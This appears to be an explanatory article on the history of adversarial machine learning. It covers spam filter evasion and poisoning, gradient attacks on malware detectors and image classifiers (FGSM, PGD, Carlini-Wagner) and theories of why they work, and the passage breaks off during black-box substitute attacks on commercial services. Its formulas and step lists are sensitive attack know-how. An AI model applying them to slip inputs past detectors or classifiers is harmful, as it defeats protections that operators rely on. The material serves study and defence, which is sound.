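# Attacks on machine learning systems since 2014 and the growth of the attack literature

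## What is an attack on a machine learning system, and what was known before 2014?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail and how designers can stop them. Machine learning systems, such as spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition gates and chatbots, are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. In an attack, someone causes a mistake that benefits them by choosing the input or tampering with the examples the system learns from. The subject became widely known after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that image recognition could fail on pictures altered too slightly for people to notice. Research on the same problem in email and file scanning began about ten years earlier, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

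This definition excludes much of what news reports call AI attacks. A fraudster who drafts phishing letters with a language model uses machine learning, but the victim is a human reader. Someone who steals the password to a server with a model on it has committed an ordinary break-in. An attack can both use machine learning and target it. In one of the early experiments below, a programmer used one learning spam filter to defeat another, and the experiment is included because the target was a machine learning system.

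### How a classifier reaches its answer

Most of the early work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the pixel values of a photograph or numbers recording which words occur in an email. Many classifiers choose the label by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

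A simple spam filter might add up a weight for each word it knows and block any message that scores above 3. If "free" has weight 2.0 and "winner" has 1.5, a message with both scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", a word typical of office mail, with weight −0.8. The score falls to 2.7 and the message passes, although the offer is unchanged and any reader would still call it spam.

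The naive Bayes filters of the early 2000s calculated their weights by counting words. Each weight is the logarithm of how many times more often a word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. If the weights above are natural logarithms, "free" is about 7.4 times as common in spam, and "meeting" is less than half as common. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent of the others, so a word typical of legitimate mail can offset part of the weight of a word typical of spam.

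Other models get their weights from training. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the loss is small. Each adjustment uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed while the model processes new inputs, a stage called inference.

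An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the same arithmetic to compute how the score would change if she nudged each number in the *input*. For the toy filter, this gradient is the list of weights, so the best word to add is always the one with the most negative weight, whatever else the message contains. For a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple calculations, the gradient differs from one input to the next, but the chain rule of calculus still gives it exactly.

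### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Judging whether a system is secure requires a threat model, which is a statement of who is attacking the system and with what means. Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field.

An attacker's goal includes the kind of damage she wants to do. In an integrity violation, she gets her own spam or malware through while the system works normally for everyone else. In an availability violation, she causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. A privacy violation gives her information about the model, its users or its data. She may also want a specific error. Getting a face recognition system to mistake someone for a particular employee is harder than getting it not to recognise him.

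An attacker's knowledge of a system can include its training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows all four, and black-box if she sees only the model's outputs. In the wide range of cases between these, the attacker knows roughly how the system works, collects similar data, trains a substitute model to imitate the target, and prepares the attack on the substitute. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

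Authors draw these lines in different places. In *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues count an attack as white-box if the adversary has some information about the model or its training data. Biggio and Roli doubt that a strictly black-box attacker exists. Anyone attacking a network that recognises animals knows that it takes in pixels and learned from pictures of animals. A malware author needs at least some idea of the features a detector uses, because padding a file with code that never runs will not help against a detector that monitors what programs do when they run.

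An attacker's capability is what she can change. She may control the training data, or only the inputs to a trained model. The application sets further limits; altered malware, for example, must still do its damage. Researchers usually also limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε in the later literature.

The main classes of attack follow from these choices.

| Class | What the attacker does | What she gains |
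|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Alters an input to a trained model | Her own input gets the wrong label |
| Poisoning attack | Alters the data a model learns from | Errors in general, or errors she has chosen |
| Backdoor | Plants a behaviour during training that only a chosen trigger brings out | Control over inputs that carry the trigger |
| Model extraction | Queries a model to copy its behaviour or parameters | A stolen model, or a substitute on which to prepare evasion |

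The altered input in an evasion attack is what people now call an adversarial example. The toy message with "meeting" in it is one.

### Moulded fingerprints and good words

The earliest case that Biggio and Roli cite comes from biometrics. Some time before 2004, Matsumoto and colleagues showed that fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials could mislead systems that identify people. This is a borderline case of an attack on machine learning. The forger doesn't need to know how the matching software learned anything, since the software may be right about the pattern of ridges and wrong only about whether it is on a real finger.

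Spam filtering fits the definition better, and it faced real attackers from the start. The first papers on Bayesian spam filters date from 1998. Graham, a programmer whose essays did much to popularise the method, writes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the better of the two filters in those papers caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of good mail. By August 2003 he was reporting a filtering rate above 99.7%. Spammers had already begun to add innocent words and cut incriminating ones, but Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, thought these tricks were failing. His reason, given in December 2002, was that to outweigh the bad words a spammer needs words that are especially common in one person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, which the spammer cannot know.

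John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, tested this and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. His later review of the evidence, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), describes two attempts. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, with no feedback on which versions got through. Only 0.04% did, much as Graham would have predicted. In the second, he gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. He sent 10,000 versions to a single user, and whenever one got through, he trained a second filter on its random words. The second filter, which Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes the BBC as calling "evil", eventually identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first.

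An attacker could therefore discover the secret vocabulary that Graham relied on, but it took 10,000 messages for one mailbox. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, was relieved that Microsoft was already turning them off by default for unknown senders. In a mailing list exchange that February, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that around 40% of the uncommon words near his own address on public web pages occurred only in his legitimate mail. Finding words this way worked less well than feedback but required no test messages.

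Others got mixed results, which Graham-Cumming's review collects. Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 100 random words, or 50 common English ones, would get a spam email past SpamBayes but had no effect on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test emails lacked most of the header information that real filters use. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that random words made a naive Bayes filter more accurate, but that words chosen for being typical of legitimate mail did let spam through. Retraining the filter stopped every attack they tried. Graham-Cumming also noticed that firms selling other kinds of filter said the attacks worked, while supporters of Bayesian filters said they did not.

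People who worked on spam called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", though adding words to a message to get it past a trained filter is now called evasion. Some of the work was poisoning in the modern sense. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam a filter trained on, so that it learned to treat those words as suspicious. In two tests, the filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. Graham-Cumming tried the reverse, diluting the evidence against every real spam word by flooding a self-training filter with spam messages that each contained a single nonsense word. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered.

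In practice, spammers added good words to their messages and misspelled bad ones. Biggio and Roli recount that from 2005 they also moved their text into images, then covered the images with noise when filters began to read the text in them. There is less evidence that spammers used the subtler training attacks. A 2008 paper by Nelson and colleagues claimed that control of 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. In *interesting paper*, a reply on the filter's mailing list, Mason (2008) said that the idea closely resembled work from 2004 and that he had not seen spammers using it. The 2004 work was his own report with Stern and Shepherd, so he had a stake in the claim of resemblance but hardly any in the claim about spammers.

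### From tricks to theory

The work described so far was trial and error. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), from the University of Washington, gave the first formal treatment, describing spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost for the adversary, and getting a message through has a value. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that takes the message below the threshold, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivery is worth.

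In the toy filter, the spammer has to lower the message's score by 0.5 points. Suppose that adding "meeting" costs her one unit and lowers the score by 0.8, while deleting "winner" lowers it by 1.5 but costs three units because the advertisement then sells less. Either change is enough, so she adds "meeting", which costs less. With thousands of words, the choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly in general, but Dalvi and colleagues gave a method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. They then adapted the classifier to anticipate such changes, and in their spam experiments it could do far better than an ordinary one.

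Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all the other's parameters, though they granted that this was unlikely in practice. In their 2005 paper *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending queries. The toy filter illustrates how queries can reveal information about a linear model. A spammer whose message is only just blocked can add candidate words one at a time and see which of them get it through. Each word that works has a strongly negative weight, and she can learn this without looking inside the filter. Lowd and Meek worked out efficient procedures of this general kind for linear classifiers and tried them on spam data.

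In a 2006 paper, *Can machine learning be secure?*, Barreno and colleagues extended the question from spam to machine learning in general. They sorted attacks into those made during training and those made afterwards, and discussed possible countermeasures. Biggio and Roli's threat model developed from that scheme. By 2010 researchers also had a rough remedy for linear filters, which was to spread the weight over many words. If the best innocent word in the toy example weighed −0.1 instead of −0.8, the spammer would need six such words to get below the threshold.

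### Gradients against curved boundaries

Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. A good word helps any message get past a linear filter, but its effect in a nonlinear one depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker has no fixed list of good words to find. Early in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this hope. They built a detector for malicious PDF files using a nonlinear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a curved boundary and as wide a margin as possible. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files.

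The refutation appeared later the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its co-authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, argued that the attacker needs no list of good features, because the gradient supplies the best direction at any given point. Write g(x) for the classifier's score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and x₀ for the original malicious file. The attack looks for

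minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the distance between the two files and d_max is the perturbation budget. The procedure starts at x₀, computes the gradient, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step overshoots the budget, it pulls the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps no longer help. The attack goes for the lowest score within reach, since a file that barely crosses the boundary can be caught again by a slight shift of the threshold. The toy message at 2.7 would fall to a threshold of 2.6.

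The score can be flat or meaningless in regions where the classifier had no training examples, so the gradient there is not useful. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry, that rewards a file for resembling known legitimate ones.

They tested the method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs. The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords, and the attack could only add keywords, because removing them tends to break the file. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear support vector machine. The nonlinear version required more added keywords but could also be evaded. An attacker with only 100 files, labelled by querying the target, could train a substitute model and do nearly as well as one with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli later described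 this as the first experiment to show transferability.

Small neural networks with a single hidden layer at first looked much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the score, where the plain gradient method could not get started. The networks became much easier to evade once mimicry gave the search a direction, which showed that their apparent robustness was specific to the plain gradient method.

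These results are limited because the classifiers were research models trained on 500 files at a time, and the experiment altered keyword counts rather than the files themselves. The paper argues, plausibly, that turning the new counts back into a working file is easy. Its conclusion about nonlinear models has held up. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits it with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded, and traces later attacks on programs and images to the same optimisation.

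### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly out of irritation that papers on deep networks, the many-layered neural networks behind modern image recognition, had begun to treat 2014 as the start of the subject. They call this the subject's primary misconception and date the field to 2004, with the work of Dalvi and colleagues. In their view, the newer papers had rediscovered substitute models, iterative gradient attacks, and the defence of training on simulated attacks, a form of which Dalvi and colleagues had already proposed. The NIPS machine learning conference had hosted a workshop on the topic in 2007.

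They have a stake in the claim, since their strongest evidence is their own 2013 paper, and they overstate one detail. *Wild Patterns* credits that paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms. But the paper's digit experiment, which altered a "3" so that the classifier read it as a "7", targeted a linear support vector machine. The nonlinear results were all on PDFs. The main point doesn't depend on this detail, and others share it. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the later work, also date the first publication to 2004 and regret that papers on deep networks leave out the older ones.

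Work published in 2014 differed from earlier research in using much smaller alterations and in studying deep networks. In the older papers, a spammer could rewrite any amount of an email as long as it still worked as an advertisement. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label of an image, and found that people could hardly see it. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to understand what deep networks had learned rather than to attack them, and expected that turning one object into another would take visible changes to the object or its background.

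Biggio and Roli reply that it doesn't matter in security whether a change is small, because an attacker will use any change she can get away with. Serban and colleagues agree that a machine cannot tell a small alteration from a large one, so both do equal harm. This is right about spam and malware, but it doesn't explain why the result alarmed people who had no interest in either. Nobody expects a word-counting filter to understand an email, but many people did suppose that a network that named photographs correctly was responding to roughly what they saw in them. The 2013 paper would not have led anyone to predict the result either, because its neural networks were tiny and had at first been the hardest of its targets to fool. The field began in 2004 or a little before, and researchers began studying adversarial examples in deep networks ten years later, largely without having read the earlier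 work.

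## What did the adversarial example papers of 2014 show?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, introduced the search for barely visible changes to images that cause neural networks to misclassify them. It appeared online in December 2013 and at the ICLR conference in 2014. Two more papers followed in December 2014. One presented images that people can't recognize but that networks classify with near certainty, and the other gave a much faster attack and an explanation of why it works. The attacks have held up, but researchers still dispute the explanation.

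### The smallest change that alters a label

Let x be the list of an image's pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and looked for the shortest list of changes r that would make the network f assign it:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a fixed outcome. Biggio and colleagues had instead limited the size of the change and minimised the score within that limit.

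Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives a solver no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the training loss, computed as if l were the correct answer:

minimise c·‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

A small constant c produces the label l, and raising c shrinks the change, but too large a value may leave the label as it was. The procedure tries different values of c and keeps the smallest change that still produces l. For each c it runs box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard solver that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. This would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but the loss of a deep network isn't, so even smaller changes may exist than the ones the paper reports.

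The researchers tried the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images, and on AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube frames, and the method worked on all of them. AlexNet labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich", and people could not tell the altered ImageNet pictures from the originals.

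More surprisingly, the same altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into halves and trained three networks. They trained A and B on the same half but gave them layers of different sizes, and trained C on the other half with the same layers as A. Of the images altered to fool A, B misclassified 26.2% and C only 5.9%. Random noise of the same strength produced error rates of 2% to 3%. When they enlarged the changes, raising the root-mean-square change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1, B misclassified 98% and C 43%, while the error rate with random noise stayed under 3%. Some images therefore transferred even with the smallest changes that fooled A, but high transfer rates required larger changes. Attackers later used this transferability against models they could only query.

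Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are rare but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers are spread among the reals. This would explain why a test set hardly ever contains one.

### Confident answers about static

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images using an evolutionary algorithm instead of starting from a photograph. The algorithm mutates an image at random, submits it to the network, and keeps it if the network's confidence in any class is higher than the best so far for that class. The search needs only the confidence scores, not gradients.

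In one version, each pixel mutated separately, which produced images like television static. Within 50 generations, an MNIST network was assigning such images to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, though static reached 99% in 45 classes. In another version, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated motifs. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns was 88.11%, about the same as for natural images.

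The patterns contained features of the classes assigned to them. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, without assembling them into an object. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides the entire space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier would then label an image deep inside that region with high confidence even if the image resembles no photograph.

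Retraining the network with a "fooling image" class added to the training data made no difference on MNIST, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, it lowered the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, partly because the network had learned to recognise the generator's style. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterns from an art website, which used the same kind of formula as the generator, into the fooling class, although people could tell what many of them depicted.

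Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought this evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least on small images. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network. The network gave 98.35% of them a digit label with a probability above one half, and its average confidence on these was 92.8%.

### One step along the gradient

The main contribution of Goodfellow and colleagues was an attack that needs a single gradient. They called it the fast gradient sign method:

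x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The attacker computes how the loss would change with each pixel and keeps only the signs of these numbers. She then adds ε to every pixel where the sign is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This raises the loss for the correct label, usually enough that the network outputs a different label, though the attacker doesn't choose which one.

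Here the budget ε is the most that any one pixel may change. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this step would be the best possible within the budget, because each pixel would contribute separately and there would be no reason to move any of them by less than ε.

The method became famous through a picture of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the GoogLeNet network labelled the result a gibbon.

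The MNIST experiments allowed much larger changes to each pixel, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per digit, got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper model that was then among the best on this data, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size of the changes on the ground that each MNIST pixel really encodes only "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is fair, but the changes are visible, so the digits are a different kind of evidence from the panda. The change per pixel is also about four times what Szegedy and colleagues' slower search had needed on MNIST. On ImageNet, where the changes are smaller, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*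 (2018) puts the error rate under this attack at about 63% to 69%.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their explanation with a single weighted sum. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may change each input by 0.02. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, and together they add 2.0. In the toy spam filter, half a point was enough. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, with a typical total of only 0.002 × √1000, or about 0.06.

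In general, for a model with n inputs and average weight magnitude m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The budget limits ε but not n, so the more inputs a model has, the further an attacker can move the score with changes too small to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this surprises people because nobody has intuitions about spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

Designers make deep networks behave like weighted sums over short distances because that makes them easier to train. One common unit, for example, passes on its input when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity supports this view. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's scores as ε grew. The scores formed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers covered wide, continuous stretches, which counts against the comparison with rational numbers.

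Linearity could also explain transfer, if networks trained on the same task end up with roughly the same weights. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an image altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images made for it, but it was the only model with low confidence when wrong, averaging 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly to new images, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper versions, every one that resisted attack did badly on its training data.

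A faster attack made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but running L-BFGS for each one was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its altered version, and recomputed the alterations as the network changed. This training reduced a maxout network's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error on clean digits from 1.14% to 0.78% on average for networks of the same size. Training with random noise of the same magnitude left the adversarial error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the changes.

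The 17.9% is an error rate against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it is little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who takes more steps. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

### Other budgets and slower attacks

Later white-box methods differ in how they measure the size of a change and in how much computation they use to find a small one. Three measures are common. L∞, used in the fast gradient sign method, is the largest change to any single pixel value. L₂, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised, is the Euclidean length of the change. L₀ is the number of values changed, regardless of the size of each change.

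A perturbation budget is meaningful only with a stated measure of size. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an L₂ length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Turning 49 pixels from black to white gives the same length. The first change makes the image look greyer, while the second adds a blot that could turn a 3 into an 8. None of the three measures matches what people notice very well, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and compare.

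Papernot and colleagues designed their 2015 saliency map attack for L₀. It computes how every output responds to every pixel, ranks pairs of pixels by how much they would raise the target label and lower the rest, changes the top-ranked pair, and repeats. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, while a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 11 billion, so the method suits small images.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, looks for the nearest decision boundary in L₂. If a boundary is flat, the shortest path to it is at right angles, and the distance is the gap in scores divided by the length of the gradient. For the 1,000-input model above, closing a gap of 2.0 takes a change of length 2.0 / 3.16 = 0.63, again about 0.02 per input. Real boundaries curve a little, so DeepFool takes the step, recalculates and repeats until the label changes.

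Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to Szegedy and colleagues' formulation and made attacks for all three measures. Their main improvement was to replace the training loss with the gap between the target label's raw score and the highest score among the other labels. The training loss can become almost flat when a network is very confident, which stalls a gradient attack, just as flat regions had stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack. They used their attacks to show that defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, offered little protection.

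Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard test in 2017, repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size. Whenever the total change to the input exceeds the allowed limit, the method moves the result back within that limit, as Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors did.

| Attack | What it looks for | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS (Szegedy and colleagues) | Smallest L₂ change that gives a chosen label | A full optimisation for each value of c |
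| Fast gradient sign (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Higher loss within an L∞ budget | One gradient |
| Saliency map (Papernot and colleagues) | Fewest altered pixels that give a chosen label | A gradient for every label, and a ranking of pixel pairs, at each step |
| DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Smallest L₂ change that gives any wrong label | Usually a few steps, with gradients for several labels |
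| Carlini and Wagner | Smallest change in L₀, L₂ or L∞ that gives a chosen label | Often thousands of gradients |
| Projected gradient descent (Madry and colleagues) | Highest loss within a fixed budget | Tens or hundreds of gradients |

The choice of attack affects how robust a network appears to be. A network that resists one gradient step may still fail against fifty, and several defences later seemed effective only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks.

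### Is the model at fault, or the data?

The linear argument proves that aligned changes move the score further than random ones, but not that they must outweigh the evidence in the image. With ten times as many inputs and weights of the same size, an attacker can move the score ten times as far, but the image itself may also produce scores ten times as large. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews the rival theories and credits Tanay and Griffin with several arguments in 2016 that linearity was not a sufficient explanation. They proposed that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data in directions where real images hardly vary. The tilt doesn't reduce accuracy, because ordinary images don't move in those directions.

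*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, in practice, adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as the number of inputs grew. It leaves open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data or the way deep networks are built.

All of these accounts treat adversarial examples as a defect in the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that the network is picking up real patterns in the data that people don't see. Suppose dogs and cats differ in snout shape and also in a faint texture, which a network measures as +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. Training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses both. An attacker who can shift the texture measure by 0.1 can turn a dog's +0.05 into a cat's −0.05 while barely changing the snout.

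Their definitions use a label y, which is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a feature f, which is any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The texture's average is 0.05 without the attack and −0.05 with it, so the texture is useful but non-robust.

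To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled each image with that wrong label, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

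The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one network, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. A harsher version gave all dogs one wrong label, all cats another, and so on, so a network that learned from features such as snouts would get every real photograph wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

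In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Transfer also fits the account, since networks that learn from similar data will find similar faint patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

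This is the best experiment in the debate, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are noise. It conflicts less with the linearity explanation. A linear model's weights also reflect real differences between classes, so a change aligned with them would carry information that another model could learn. Goodfellow and colleagues described how small signals add up, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that at least some of those signals are useful for classification.

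Two critics narrowed the claim, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss both in their paper. Goh found that traces of the robust features leak into the randomly labelled set, though they explain only a little of the accuracy of networks trained on it. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* raised a broader objection. It found that the features Ilyas and colleagues had extracted from networks trained on labelled images were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. This suggests that the features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to general facts about cats and dogs.

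### Too many features in too few dimensions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Szegedy and colleagues also found in their 2013 paper that single units deep in a network are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On normal images, few features are active at once and the interference is small. The linear argument also applies here, inside the network, because an attacker can activate many features at once, each by a tiny amount, so that the interference adds up on the feature she wants.

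Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and found only indirect signs that robust versions had less of it. They think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, but evidence from one indirect measure is not enough to support that.

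Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and adversarial training made it discard exactly the 70 faint ones. But the attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, several times the largest value a faint feature could take. Keeping the faint features would have done little to improve the network's performance under attack, so the design nearly guaranteed this result.

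The most careful test is by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a small artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the angles between features, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features.

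The result was weaker on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and measured how well the angles between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier labelled only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference in that layer therefore explains least about the most accurate classifiers, although heavy regularisation, a common way of limiting a network's weights, restored the effect without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist. They point out that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that this weakness may differ between networks.

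## What can an attacker do who can only query a model?

Most of the attacks described so far compute a gradient from the network's parameters. Companies that sell access to a model keep those parameters on their own servers and send customers only an answer, such as a label, a confidence score or a piece of text. Research since 2016 has answered much of the objection that real attackers could not use the attacks published in 2014. An attacker who sees only answers can make adversarial examples, copy a model, and learn things about the people whose data trained it. Some of these attacks need no queries to the target and others need millions, so much of the later debate has been about how many queries an attack needs.

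### Attacking through a substitute

Transferability lets an attacker prepare her examples on a substitute model. But training a good deep network for this purpose took tens of thousands of labelled examples, which few attackers have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by using the target itself to label the data. Their attack has five steps:

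1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. She sends them to the target and records the labels it returns.
3. She trains a substitute model on the labelled inputs.
4. For each input, she adds a copy moved a small step in the direction to which the substitute is most sensitive. This doubles the set, and she goes back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, she makes adversarial examples on the substitute, using the fast gradient sign method, and sends them to the target.

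Step 4 turns each input x into x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where y is the label the target gave x, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is 0.1. This is meant to concentrate queries where the target's answer is changing. When the researchers queried random noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn. Six rounds starting from 100 digits take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries, and by the same formula 150 digits take 9,600.

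The researchers tried this on three commercial services that trained models for their customers. They uploaded the MNIST digits to each service, let it train a classifier, and attacked the classifier using only the labels it returned. For the attacks on Amazon and Google, the substitute was logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

| Service | Substitute | Queries | Altered digits that the service got wrong |
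|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 84.24% |
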